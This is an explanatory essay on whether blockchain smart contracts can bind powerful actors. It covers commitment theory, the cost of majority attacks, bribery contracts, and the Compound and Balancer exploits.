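# Can code-enforced commitments bind powerful actors when breaking them pays off?

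## What a code-enforced commitment is and how a blockchain enforces one

A code-enforced commitment is a promise that software carries out and that the person who made it is not supposed to be able to stop or change afterwards. The best-known examples are smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. These programs move assets when set conditions hold. Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, defined the term "smart contract" in 1994, years before the first blockchain. Wall (2016), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, recounts one of Szabo's examples, a car bought on credit. If the borrower misses a payment, software returns control of the keys to the lender. Supporters hope that such promises will hold even when a powerful party would gain by breaking them, and about a decade of blockchain history now offers some evidence on whether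 they do.

Suppose Maria is starting a business and promises her partner to leave $100,000 of her own money untouched until 1 January 2030. She can keep the money in her ordinary account, with her partner trusting her character or her concern for her reputation. She can sign a contract, perhaps with a notary holding the money, so that the partner can go to court if it disappears. Or she can send the money to a smart contract whose code releases nothing before that date. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), a paper on how players can pay one another to cooperate, lists the same three options and says the choice depends on the circumstances. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that reputation works only where people can monitor each other and are patient enough to care about the future, while legal contracts leave things out and cost a lot to enforce.

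Banks offered accounts that locked money until a set date long before blockchains existed. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2005) describes one such account, which the researchers designed with a rural bank in the Philippines. Customers chose a date or a target sum and could not withdraw before they reached it. The account paid only the ordinary 4 percent interest. Of 710 customers who received the offer, 202 accepted, and 140 of those chose a date. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more among the customers who got the offer than in the control group. A signed contract and a bank clerk enforced the lock, and the clerk could make exceptions for a hospital bill, a death certificate or proof of a move out of the area. A customer with a target sum could also borrow the missing amount for five minutes and then withdraw everything, though the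 researchers saw no sign that anyone did. A smart contract with the same terms would allow the same workaround, but it could not read a hospital bill to make an exception.

### Why a promise needs a device

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that backing out becomes impossible or leaves it worse off. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through. A commitment device is an arrangement that removes or penalises a later choice so that others can rely on the promise. A binding commitment isn't always credible. Maria might lock up her money without telling anyone, which limits her freedom and gains her nothing. Her partner might also believe in a lock to which she has kept a spare key, in which case he trusts a commitment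 that doesn't bind her.

*Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) places commitment devices on a scale from soft ones, where failure brings only some embarrassment, to the hardest, which take an option away altogether. A penalty that leaves the option open works only if it outweighs what the promiser would gain by breaking the promise.

Maria needs a commitment device even if she is sincere, because her interests will change. When she makes the promise, she wants her partner's investment and is willing to leave her own money alone to get it. Once the partner has paid in, she has what she wanted and could use the $100,000 elsewhere. The partner can foresee this and may refuse to invest, in which case Maria loses the deal because she is free to break her word. The economist Thomas Schelling saw the same logic in company law. Textbooks list a "right" to be sued among the privileges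 of corporations, and it is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, called it the power to accept a commitment.

The better-known example in Schelling's essay is an army that burns the bridge behind it. The army can no longer retreat, so an enemy who knows this must expect a fight to the end. Schelling's more careful example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. Paying $19,000 would now cost him $24,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so a seller who understands this can only take $16,000 or lose the sale.

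Schelling then points out that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so it has good reason to accept. This kind of contract therefore only moves the negotiation to somebody else. Schelling's remedy, given in a parenthesis, is to bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much. A public blockchain is close to a large-scale version of this remedy.

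Ulysses faced a different problem, since the person he had to bind was himself. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drove sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and ordered them to ignore anything he said later. Bryan and colleagues reserve the term "commitment device" for such cases and exclude moves meant to influence other people, but promises between parties with opposed interests call for a wider definition that includes those moves. The story also shows that such a device depends on the people enforcing it. The crew could have untied him at any moment, but they had wax in their ears and could hear neither the Sirens nor his pleading.

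### How a blockchain carries out a rule

On Ethereum, the main blockchain for smart contracts, Maria's deposit goes through these steps, most of which the project's documentation page *Transactions* describes.

1. Maria's software writes a transaction. It names her address, the contract's address, the amount, the function to run and the most she will pay in fees. It also carries a counter, so that nobody can submit the same transaction twice. She signs it with her private key, a secret number.
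2. The software broadcasts the transaction to the network, where it waits in a pool with others.
3. A validator, one of the operators who order transactions, picks it up, runs it and puts it into a block. Ethereum's validators qualify by putting up a stake of ether, the chain's currency. Bitcoin's equivalents, the miners, compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power. Both collect fees for their work.
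4. Every other full node, meaning a computer with its own copy of the ledger, checks the block by running the same transactions. The same code and the same starting point must give the same result everywhere, and nodes discard a block that contains an invalid transaction.
5. The ledger has a new state, with $100,000 worth of ether moved from Maria's account to the contract. As time passes the network marks the block "justified" and then "finalized". By the documentation's estimate, changing it after that would take an attack costing many billions of dollars.

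A contract on Ethereum cannot start a transaction, so nothing happens on 1 January 2030 until somebody requests the money. If Maria requests it in 2028, the code compares the current block's timestamp with the release date and the withdrawal fails, though she still pays a fee for the attempt. The same request succeeds in 2030. A date is easy to check because every block carries a timestamp. If she had locked the money until her daughter started university, someone would have to report the enrolment to the chain, and the promise would depend on that person's honesty. This is an example of the oracle problem, which is that a contract has no direct access to facts outside the blockchain and must rely on someone or something to supply them.

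One of the two mathematical tools that secure the ledger is the digital signature. It guarantees that whoever holds the private key authorised exactly this message, and anyone can check it against the matching public key. It does not prove that the holder is the rightful owner, since a thief with the key can also sign, or that the holder understood the message. According to the Ethereum page, users often approve strings of code they cannot read, which is known as blind signing.

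A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data, and changing a single character of the data produces a different fingerprint. SHA-256, the hash function that Bitcoin uses, has 2^256 possible outputs. Finding two inputs with the same output would take about 2^128 attempts, or about 36 trillion years at the Bitcoin network's 2015 speed. Each block contains the hash of the block before it, so altering an old entry would change every later hash, and every node would detect the change.

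Signatures and hashes therefore make forgery infeasible and tampering obvious, but they do not stop the people who run the nodes from installing different software and agreeing on a different ledger. *Game Manipulators* (2023) says that a deposit in a smart contract, unlike one with a notary, needs no third party. This is true in that no single person holds the money. But Maria has in effect replaced the notary with the many people who run the nodes, and her partner's protection is the difficulty of getting them to agree on a different ledger.

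The rule can depend on more than a date. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) study contracts in which each player commits in advance to how they will react to the others. For example, Maria's money goes into a joint project only if her partner's does too. They prove that such commitments can support outcomes that are better for everyone than those the players would reach without them, even when the players meet only once and can't punish each other later. Contracts can also be used to make threats. *Game Manipulators* analyzes threats of the form "pay me a fee, or I will distort the game you are playing", which are credible only because the contract binds the person making them.

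### Ways to set the code aside

An override is any act that sets aside what the code would have done. The main kinds, applied to Maria's deposit, look like this.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard fork | A change of the chain's rules that old software rejects | New rules pay Maria her deposit in 2028; operators who disagree stay on the old chain |
| Soft fork | A change that only narrows what the rules allow, so old software still accepts the new blocks | Updated nodes reject every withdrawal from Maria's contract |
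| Rollback | A return of the ledger to an earlier state, which erases later transactions | The ledger goes back to the day before the deposit, and everybody's payments since then vanish |
| Freeze | A block on particular addresses or assets | 2030 arrives and Maria's money still cannot move |
| Halt | A stop to the whole chain | Validators produce no new blocks, so nobody can withdraw anything |
| Privileged key | A key with which one person or a group can pause or alter a contract or chain | The programmer changes "2030" to "2028" |

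These overlap, since operators can use a soft fork to freeze an address. Some forks override nothing, such as the soft fork that gave Bitcoin an instruction for locking money until a set date. It followed a 2014 proposal to repurpose an instruction that did nothing.

A group that holds emergency powers of this kind under limits is often called a security council. A majority attack doesn't require anyone to grant the attacker such powers. An attacker with more than half of a chain's mining power can produce blocks faster than everyone else combined and replace recent ones. The attacker could undo Maria's deposit or delay her withdrawal, but couldn't release the money early, because the other nodes would still reject a block that broke the contract's rule.

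A timelock, such as Maria's contract, makes an action wait until a set time. Programmers also put timelocks on privileged keys, so that a change to a contract takes effect only, say, a week after it is announced, and users have time to leave first. An earlier, mechanical version is the time lock on a bank vault, which Schelling mentions as a defence against threats, because robbers gain nothing by threatening a manager who cannot open the door.

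Overrides also differ in whom they benefit. A restitution override returns stolen or lost assets to their owners, while a self-serving override mainly benefits the people who decide on it. The two can be hard to tell apart. Wall worries that if a blockchain's community settles disputes, the participants may vote for their own commercial interests, which a disinterested court would not have.

### Whom the code binds

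"Powerful" can describe three positions. One is that of a contract's maker, who wrote the code and may have put money into it. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes smart contracts as programs whose creator no longer controls their execution once they are on the chain. This is accurate if the maker kept no privileged key.

The people who jointly run the chain are in a stronger position. They include the validators, the developers who write the node software and the users who decide whether to install it. Rodrigues (2018), in *Law and the Blockchain*, notes that programmers cannot change released code on their own, but the community can if it is persuaded. In 2013, for example, a flawed Bitcoin software release split the ledger into two competing chains. The developers went back to the older version, and transactions on the other chain became invalid. On a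 permissioned chain, the company or consortium that picks the validators can replace as many blocks as it likes.

A state is outside the system but has power over both groups. It cannot forge Maria's signature, but it can fine or jail her, and it can give orders to any validators and developers it can find. Rodrigues argues that the chain has no "legal intervention point", meaning no place in the code where a judge's ruling could take effect, so the law has to act on identifiable people instead. The amount of protection this gives depends on how many of the people the state would need to act on can be identified.

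A government may therefore be able to break Maria's lock even if Maria can't, so a claim that code binds the powerful means little unless it specifies which actors.

Leaving a system is also different from breaking its rules. Suppose a company promises to give away one percent of its revenue through a smart contract, then quietly starts collecting its revenue elsewhere. The contract still works correctly on whatever it receives, but the company is no longer keeping its promise. The distinction is harder to apply when a blockchain forks, or splits into versions with different rules. In 2016, most of Ethereum's users adopted new rules to recover money taken from The DAO, an investment fund built from smart contracts, while a minority continued under the old rules as Ethereum Classic. Strictly speaking, the majority had left and the original rule still stood. But the majority's currency was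 worth more, so anyone who had relied on the old outcome was left with the less valuable currency.

Finally, a rule can appear in code without the code enforcing it. A company can publish a program that caps its spending but run it on its own servers, where an employee can edit it. *Conditional Recall* lists modification after inspection among the standing problems of commitments that rest on reading another party's program. Putting the program on a blockchain helps only if nobody has kept a way to change it. If Maria's contract includes a function that lets her reset the release date, her partner still has to rely on her goodwill, even though anyone can read the date in the code.

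## The argument that code can bind a powerful actor

Suppose a cryptocurrency exchange promises its customers that it will keep a reserve of coins at one address until 2030. To back the promise, it puts $50 million into a smart contract that pays the money to the customers if any coins leave that address early. The exchange is rich, employs good lawyers and runs many validators. The argument that the contract still binds the exchange has five premises.

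1. The rule runs without the exchange's cooperation. Once the coins move, any customer can trigger the payout, and the exchange doesn't have to sign anything.
2. Neither the exchange nor its allies can override the rule for less than they would gain. Here the gain is up to $50 million.
3. No outside power will compel an override. If the exchange goes bankrupt, for instance, no judge manages to divert the $50 million to its other creditors.
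4. The code and its cryptography are sound. No bug lets the exchange withdraw the money, and nobody can forge a signature.
5. The rule depends only on facts the code can observe. The ledger shows whether coins have left the address. It doesn't show whether the exchange has secretly pledged the same coins to a lender.

If all five hold, the customers get their money whatever the exchange wants by then. One false premise can be enough to free it.

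### The case for the argument

Szabo's model for a smart contract was the vending machine. Anyone with coins can buy from it without the owner present, and a lockbox protects the takings. Szabo added that the lockbox should hold less than it would cost to break into. He claimed that code can make breach expensive, sometimes prohibitively so, which is easier to defend than the claim that code makes breach impossible.

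Szabo also borrowed from auditing. Large firms divide each sale among the warehouse, the sales desk and the cashier, who report separately to the accountants, so a thief needs accomplices. A public blockchain takes this precaution to an extreme by having every full node check every block. Szabo concedes in his essay *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability* that this causes a "dreadful reduction in computational efficiency". He argues that, in return, people from many countries can use the same institution because it depends less on any one country's laws and customs.

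In *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, Holden and Malani (2019) apply the idea to hold-up, a problem that ordinary contracts handle badly. Hold-up happens when one party has invested in a deal and the other then demands better terms. In a classic American case, a salmon canner shipped fishermen from San Francisco to Alaska for $50 a season plus two cents a fish. On arrival, they refused to work for less than $100. The trial court sided with the fishermen in 1901, but the appeals court sided with the canner. The fishermen may have had a real grievance about their nets, or they may have seen that the canner was stuck, and a court has no reliable way to tell which.

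Holden and Malani illustrate the damage with a hypothetical deal in which Apple buys a piece of glass from Corning. Apple can spend $5 on phone features that raise the glass's value to it from $32 to $40, and Corning can spend $5 to cut its production cost from $16 to $10. If both invest, the deal yields $40 − $10 − $5 − $5 = $20. But they will renegotiate the price after investing and split any gains equally, so Apple would keep only $4 of its $8 gain and Corning $3 of its $6. Since neither would recover its $5, neither invests, and the deal yields $32 − $16 = $16.

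Economists have designed a solution. Corning gets the right to insist on a default trade, in which it receives $23.33 and has a five-in-six chance of having to deliver the glass. Apple gets the right to make one final offer. Under the default trade, the lower production cost saves Corning five-sixths of $6 on average, which equals the $5 it spent, so it is willing to invest. Apple's offer only has to match what Corning would get from the default, so Apple keeps the full $8 from its own investment. With both companies investing, the total returns to $20.

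The scheme works only if both companies stick to the procedure. They could write a heavy penalty into the contract, but parties often renegotiate penalties once something triggers them, and courts may refuse to enforce a penalty larger than the actual damage. Holden and Malani propose putting the penalty in a smart contract, where they believe the parties cannot renegotiate it and courts cannot reverse it. They call government the biggest obstacle, because courts or Congress could ban such contracts. They think a ban is unlikely, since blockchains are valuable to the financial industry and both sides want the terms when they sign. That is a reasonable argument against expecting a general ban, but a weaker one against expecting a judge to intervene in an individual case when one party objects.

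The paper also describes a partial answer to the oracle problem. No program can measure what the glass is worth to Apple, but both companies know. Each reports either $40 or $32, and if the reports differ, both pay a large fine to a third party. A company that expects the other to tell the truth does best by telling it too. But if the truth is $40 and each expects the other to report $32, each does best by reporting $32 as well. Versions with several rounds remove this false outcome, but Holden and Malani cite theoretical work, some of it Holden's, in which those versions fail once the parties' shared knowledge is slightly imperfect.

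A contract can also bind someone who can cancel it. *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture* (Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes, 2021) considers a seller with one durable item and a buyer who values it at either $3 or $1. Suppose there is a 95 percent chance that the buyer values it at $3. If the seller could commit to a price of $3 forever, she would expect to earn $2.85. But if the buyer refuses today, she will be tempted to lower the price tomorrow, and the buyer waits because he knows this. The economist Ronald Coase conjectured that a seller who can change her price quickly will charge close to $1 almost at once.

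Now the seller uses a smart contract that she can cancel at any time. The buyer reports his value to the contract, which keeps it secret from her. With these numbers, the paper's formulas give the following contract.

- A buyer who reports $3 gets the item immediately with a probability of about 97 percent, at a price of about $1.77.
- If there is no sale, the contract makes a sale in each later period with a small probability, at whatever value the buyer reported.
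- A $3 buyer could lie and wait to pay $1, but the expected delay makes this no better than telling the truth.

After a first round with no sale, the seller may want to cancel the contract and start again, but cancelling erases the buyer's report of his value. She would then have to guess that value and could expect at most $1, slightly less than the old contract is still worth to her. So she leaves the contract running and expects $1.71 overall, however quickly she can change her mind.

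That is much less than $2.85, and the result requires that the contract can keep information secret. Data on public blockchains are usually open, so Brzustowski and colleagues suggest that the buyer encrypt his report and keep the key. The off switch is realistic, though. They cite a count in which 12 of the 15 most popular decentralised finance protocols had administrator keys.

Both papers assume that the underlying blockchain keeps running as designed. Holden and Malani say that changing it would take too much computing power or money to be practical. Brzustowski and colleagues simply assume that any sale the contract requires will go through.

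### When breaking the rule pays

Szabo's remark about the till can be turned into a general condition. A rule binds an actor only while

**gain from breaking it < cost of assembling an override + loss on the actor's own holdings + expected penalties**

Suppose the exchange has moved its reserve and wants to stop the $50 million payout. Winning over enough validators, developers and users would cost it $20 million. It owns $200 million of ether, which would lose 10 percent of its value, or $20 million, if people saw that contracts could be set aside. Its lawyers estimate a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million fine, which adds an expected cost of $5 million. The total is $45 million, less than the payout, so the exchange gains by overriding the contract. If ether would fall by 15 percent instead, the total would be $55 million and the exchange would be better off leaving the contract alone.

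All of these amounts can change after the exchange signs. It can sell its ether before an override, which removes the largest reason for restraint in the second case. An override that most users consider fair, such as one that returns stolen money, might even raise the currency's price and turn the loss on holdings into a gain. The exchange can also share its $50 million with allies, so the condition has to hold for every coalition that could carry out an override. The same calculation would apply to a penalty bond posted by an AI company.

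The effort needed to assemble an override is the hardest part to estimate, because it usually depends on persuading people. A majority attack on a mined blockchain is an exception, because it needs only computing power, which has a price.

### What it costs to outvote the miners

A majority attack is usually an attempt at a double spend. The attacker sends coins to an exchange, swaps them for other assets and withdraws those. Meanwhile he secretly mines a longer version of the ledger in which the coins went to another of his accounts. When he publishes it, the other miners' software accepts it because it is longer, and the payment to the exchange disappears.

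Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, works out what it takes to make this unprofitable. The argument has three steps.

1. Miners join while mining pays more than it costs and leave when it pays less. Total spending on mining therefore settles at about what the chain pays out in new coins and fees. If it pays $2 million an hour, honest miners spend about $2 million an hour. (Bitcoin's actual figure in recent years was about $36 million a day.)
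2. An attacker has to outpace all the honest miners together, so he must spend slightly more than $2 million an hour for as long as the attack lasts. If it takes ten hours, it costs about $20 million.
3. The chain is safe only if the attack costs more than it brings in. A prize above about $20 million is therefore worth attacking for.

In symbols, let *p* be what the chain pays miners per hour, *h* the length of the attack in hours, *A* the attacker's computing power as a multiple of the honest miners', and *V* the prize. The chain is secure only if

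*A* × *h* × *p* > *V*

If the prize for an attack grows a thousandfold, the payments must too, and the chain has to make them every hour, whether or not anyone attacks. Budish credits a 2016 blog post by Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's founder, with an early version of this point.

The $20 million is a generous estimate of the protection. An attacker with just 51 percent of Bitcoin's total computing power needs roughly ten hours to outrun about two hours' worth of blocks. With 59 percent, he would need about two hours and twenty minutes, and by Budish's figures the attack would cost under $7 million. He also collects the new coins and fees for the blocks he mines. This income covers his entire cost if his machines are as efficient as everyone else's, the mining puzzle gets no harder, and the currency keeps its price. Budish considers that case unrealistic but useful as a benchmark.

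Protecting Bitcoin against a $1 billion attack would cost about $2.6 trillion a year, and protecting it against a $40 billion attack would cost as much as the world's entire 2023 GDP. A bank needs only a few guards because it shares the police and courts with everybody else, and because the threat of prison deters robbers without the state having to carry it out each time.

A deposit gets easier to protect as more blocks follow it. If the attacker has to outrun a week of blocks, the payment per block needed to deter an attack drops from 5 percent of the prize to 0.09 percent. This helps long-lived promises, since a deposit made a year ago has a year of blocks after it. As with Maria's deposit, a majority could only undo or delay transactions. On a mined chain, the exchange could delay its customers' payout for as long as it kept its majority, but it could not take the money.

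The $20 million limit has one large exception. Bitcoin miners use chips that are useless for almost anything else, and Budish puts the value of the whole stock at about $12.5 billion. If an attack made bitcoin worthless, an attacker who had bought that much equipment would lose its full value. Counting this loss makes the chain about 2,500 times cheaper to secure. But the protection then depends on the currency collapsing, which would also ruin its honest users. Some attackers might even want a collapse, because they could profit by betting on it. In April 2024, traders had about $24 billion in open bitcoin futures on the main crypto exchanges, which suggests how much someone could bet on a crash.

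Ethereum, which replaced mining with staking in 2022, tries to punish attackers directly. A block becomes final when validators holding two-thirds of the stake have signed it. Two conflicting blocks can both become final only if validators holding at least a third of the stake signed both, and the software can then destroy those validators' stake. Budish and two co-authors proved that such a system can punish attackers who hold less than two-thirds of the stake, provided messages arrive within a known time. Attackers with two-thirds or more can withdraw their stake before the punishment takes effect, so the penalty can't deter them.

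### The attacks on Ethereum Classic

Ethereum Classic, the smaller of the two chains created by Ethereum's 2016 split, suffered four majority attacks in 2019 and 2020. Budish compiled this list from press reports.

| Date | Reported theft | Longest stretch of ledger replaced | Value of all coins the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2019 | $1.1 million | 140 blocks (about 30 minutes) | $560 million |
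| 1 August 2020 | $5.6 million | 3,700 blocks (about 13 hours) | $860 million |
| 6 August 2020 | $1.7 million | 4,200 blocks (about 15 hours) | $840 million |
| 29 August 2020 | Unknown | 7,000 blocks (about 25 hours) | $760 million |

These attacks fit the theory fairly well. Three came within a single month, so the opportunity remained after the first. The currency didn't collapse either, as its total value was only about 12 percent lower before the last attack than before the first one that August, and the wider market may explain some of that drop. Attackers' fear of destroying the value of their own assets evidently gave this chain little protection.

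However, the list doesn't show what the attackers spent, so we can't confirm from it that the prize exceeded the cost. The crypto press speculated that some attackers wanted to damage the coin as well as steal. Where the amount stolen is known, it was tiny compared with the currency's total value. Bitcoin and Ethereum had not suffered a majority attack by July 2024, and Budish thinks this may be because attackers would lose their specialised equipment or stake.

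### Replies to Budish

The most common reply is that the community would step in. Users and developers could agree on a hard fork from the moment before the attack, cancel the attacker's coins and change the mining puzzle to make his chips useless. Budish accepts that this makes attacks harder. But it relies on particular trusted people, which Bitcoin was supposed to make unnecessary, and a new puzzle would make honest miners' chips useless too. The chain would then run on ordinary computers, so the next attacker would have no specialised equipment to lose. He also asks whether a bank like Goldman Sachs would want to leave a dispute over billions of dollars to the "Bitcoin community".

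The reply creates another problem for anyone relying on a promise in code, because people who can agree within days to undo an attack can also agree to undo a contract. They would surely unite more readily against a thief than on behalf of an exchange that regrets its promise, but they would use the same process. The better this defence works, the more reason there is to think that someone could organise an override.

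Relying on the law has a similar drawback. Police and courts could find the attacker and recover the money, and Budish agrees that this would work. But a state that can punish attackers may also be able to order an override itself, which casts doubt on the third premise.

Other replies try to change the costs:

- **Counterattack.** The victim could assemble a majority of his own and restore the original ledger. Budish answers that every large user would then have to be ready to mount a majority attack at a moment's notice.
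- **More transactions.** The cost of security does not depend directly on how many transactions a block holds. A thousand times as many would cut the cost of guarding against a $1 billion attack from $25,000 per transaction to $25. More traffic could also give attackers more to steal.
- **Stopping.** One proposed design halts permanently when it detects conflicting payments. This prevents double spends, but somebody outside the system has to restart it.
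- **Comparison with banks.** Traditional finance is expensive as well. Budish estimates that trust costs it less than 0.1 percent of the money it moves, and that this cost doesn't grow in step with the size of a possible theft.

His argument doesn't rule out blockchains that secure modest sums, or that serve people willing to pay a lot to avoid banks and courts. It implies that a blockchain's record of enforcing commitments when little is at stake is weak evidence of how well it would enforce them when a lot is at stake.

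### Using smart contracts to buy an override

An attacker can pay miners instead of owning mining machines himself. Ordinary bribes require trust, because neither side can go to court if the other cheats. A miner who is paid first may keep the money and mine honestly, and a briber who promises to pay afterwards may never do so.

A smart contract removes this problem. The briber locks the money in the contract, preferably on another blockchain that the attack won't affect, and the contract pays any miner who submits a valid block extending the attacker's version of the ledger. Miners can read the terms and see that the money is there, and the briber cannot take it back. The bribe also avoids most of the oracle problem, because the evidence is a block, which code can check.

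Bribing miners to join an attack may take far less money than they would lose if it succeeded. Suppose there are a thousand equal miners, each with equipment that would lose $1 million in value if the attack succeeded. Compensating them all in full would take $1 billion. But *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (2023) points out that a single miner's decision hardly affects whether the attack succeeds. If joining raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, it costs that miner an expected $1,000. A bribe slightly above that is enough to persuade him, so bribing all thousand would cost about $1 million. A single miner who controlled the outcome would want compensation for his full loss. Spreading power among many people therefore makes each person cheaper to bribe, although it also makes a secret deal between a few insiders harder.

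A contract that makes an open offer weakens Schelling's remedy of involving too many people to negotiate with. Miners accept the offer by mining the right block, so no one has to negotiate with them.

In theory, the briber might not have to pay anything. Say a miner normally earns $100 for supporting whichever version of the ledger wins and nothing for supporting the losing one. The briber's contract promises $101 to everyone who joins the attack, but only if it fails. A miner who joins gets $101 instead of $100 if the attack fails, and $100 instead of nothing if it succeeds. Joining is better either way, so everyone joins, the attack succeeds and the briber owes nothing. The briber must still lock up enough money to pay everyone who might join a failed attack, and miners who own a lot of the currency may refuse to join because a successful attack could cut its value.

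## Contracts whose makers kept no way to stop them

The exchange's $50 million contract binds the exchange only if the exchange cannot switch it off. Useful tests of whether makers can stop their contracts come from cases where they badly wanted to. Bugs create such cases, because makers have a strong reason to stop faulty code that is giving money away, and anyone can check the ledger to see whether they succeed.

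### Compound's wait for a fix

Compound is an Ethereum service for lending and borrowing cryptocurrency. One of its contracts, the Comptroller, pays users a bonus in COMP, a token whose holders can vote on changes to the code. Compound Labs, which wrote the original contracts, had given up direct control of them. Every change had to go through a review period, a vote and a timelock, which together took at least seven days. According to Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards*, the procedure was meant to stop anyone from rushing through malicious code and to take the company out of the main decisions.

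On 29 September 2021, Proposal 62, an update to the DeFi protocol Compound, took effect after a vote of 729,781 to none. It was supposed to allow separate bonus rates for lenders and borrowers, but a bug let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* reported that Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said there were "no admin controls or community tools" to turn the payments off. He put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, or about $80 million. Then a transaction moved another 202,472 COMP from a reserve into the faulty contract. Forkast's *Bug bites DeFi protocol Compound again* valued this second batch at $68 million.

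Leshner had no way to stop the payments, so he appealed to the people who had received them. Morris (2021), in *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*, quotes his tweet asking them to return the tokens and keep 10 percent as a reward. Otherwise, he warned, the payments would be reported to the US tax authorities as income. Users objected, and he soon dropped the threats and simply asked. Recipients eventually returned about 163,000 COMP, or about 45 percent, worth some $50 million, and kept about 200,000. Nobody can say how much of the return was due to the appeal, the earlier threat or the recipients' own consciences.

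Meanwhile COMP holders tried to stop the payments by vote, as Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) describes. Within hours of the discovery, one holder proposed switching off the bonuses. The proposal won by 1,045,810 votes to 162,221, but its author withdrew it on 6 October because it would have broken other services that collect COMP automatically. A proper repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug went live. So the mandatory delay accounts for roughly the first week, and the last couple of days resulted from the choice to wait for the repair. A further proposal would cancel windfalls that users had not yet claimed, but for tokens already in users' wallets it could only record what each person owed.

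The delay therefore bound even the people who most wanted to lift it, and it cost them around $60 million in tokens. Depositors lost nothing, but the extra COMP diluted every holder's share. COMP holders could still change any rule with a week's notice, so users could rely on Compound's rules for only about a week at a time. That week gave users time to leave, but Tally Newsletter's *Issue 47* points out that the delay also hinders a rescue, and that Aave, a competitor, could bypass its normal procedure in an emergency.

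### Balancer's expired pause windows

Balancer, a decentralised exchange, made some of its contracts impossible for anyone at Balancer to stop. Depositors put two or more tokens into a pool, traders swap one token for another, and a formula in the code sets the price. For the first three months of version 2, a small group could pause trading in an emergency. "After three months, Balancer V2 becomes unstoppable," according to Balancer's documentation page *Emergency Pause*. Another page, *Vault Constants (defined in code)*, explains that the power had to expire because nobody can know who will control Balancer's governance years from now, and a permanent power to pause would leave users dependent on whoever does.

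Later types of pool had a pause window of six months. In 2023 attackers took more than $900,000 from pools that Balancer could no longer pause, and the exchange changed its mind. *Payload PR*, a proposal from spring 2024, introduced v6 of Balancer's pools for similarly priced tokens, with a pause window of four years. It called this a "shift in thinking away from truly unstoppable pools". Balancer still could not pause the older v5 pools, which continued to hold depositors' money.

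On 3 November 2025 attackers found a rounding error that affected both versions. Rounding 17.98 down to 17, for example, takes about 5 percent off a tiny trade, though the same error would be negligible in a large one. The attackers repeated such trades, distorting the pools' balances until they could withdraw more than they had put in. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) puts the theft at more than $100 million across nine blockchains.

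Balancer had hired Hypernative, a security firm whose software watches for attacks. According to the timeline in Rekt's *Balancer*, the emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes of the first alert, and a minute later every v6 pool that Balancer could pause was frozen. The v5 pools kept trading while the attackers exploited one after another.

| Pools | Pause window | What happened | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
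| v5 | Six months, expired | Nobody could pause them, and attackers drained many | Most of the roughly $95–102 million stolen |
| v6 | Four years, open until 2028 | Balancer paused them about 20 minutes after the first alert | $19.3 million protected |

The stolen amount is a range because published totals differ. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, which reports on the exchange's post-mortem, gives $121.1 million. That figure appears to include the $19.3 million that never left the v6 pools; without it, the total is about $102 million. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, cite the post-mortem for a figure of $94.8 million.

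This is close to a natural experiment, since the same flaw hit two sets of pools with the same maker on the same day. But pools weren't assigned to versions at random, and the attackers may have concentrated on v5 because nobody could interrupt them there. The $19.3 million figure is also right only if they would have emptied the v6 pools given the time. These doubts affect the estimate of how much money the pause saved, but not the first premise. Balancer paused every pool it could. With its users' money and its own reputation at stake, it clearly wanted to stop the v5 pools too, but its code gave it no way to do so.

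The closed pause window blocked a pause that Balancer wanted in order to protect its users. It would equally have blocked one meant to trap depositors' money or to favour a rival pool.

The exchange seems to have regretted giving up its power to pause so soon. Its documentation calls the belief that three months would be enough "hopelessly naive in retrospect", because serious flaws in version 2 took over two years to surface. Version 3 can be paused for four years. Elem and Talmon, whose dataset covers 705 exploits, recommend that a pause power expire only after a security milestone, such as a mathematical proof that the code is correct or a long period in which paid bug hunters find nothing critical. That seems sensible for safety, but somebody has to certify the milestone, and users would then be relying on that person.

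Makers who keep the power to stop a contract can also be pressured into using it. *Payload PR* warns that outsiders could coerce Balancer's governance into pausing pools. Like Schelling's bank manager who cannot open the vault, a maker who can't pause anything can't be forced to do so. But US prosecutors still charged developers of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where coins came from, even though nobody could alter its core contracts.

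### Recovering the money without touching the pools

The attackers got the tokens out of the v5 pools, but that did not put the tokens beyond everyone's reach. About 90 minutes after the attack began, StakeWise, which issues two of the stolen tokens, destroyed $20.7 million worth of them in the attacker's wallet and created the same number at an address it controlled. It needed no power over Balancer's pools because it had kept a power over its own tokens. (Its team afterwards started a vote to give that power up.)

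On Gnosis Chain, a smaller blockchain that runs the same kind of contracts as Ethereum, the board that oversees the bridges to other blockchains stopped the main tokens from leaving. Validators then adopted a soft fork that froze the attacker's funds. Returning the money was harder because the existing rules did not allow anyone to move the funds without a signature from the attacker's key.

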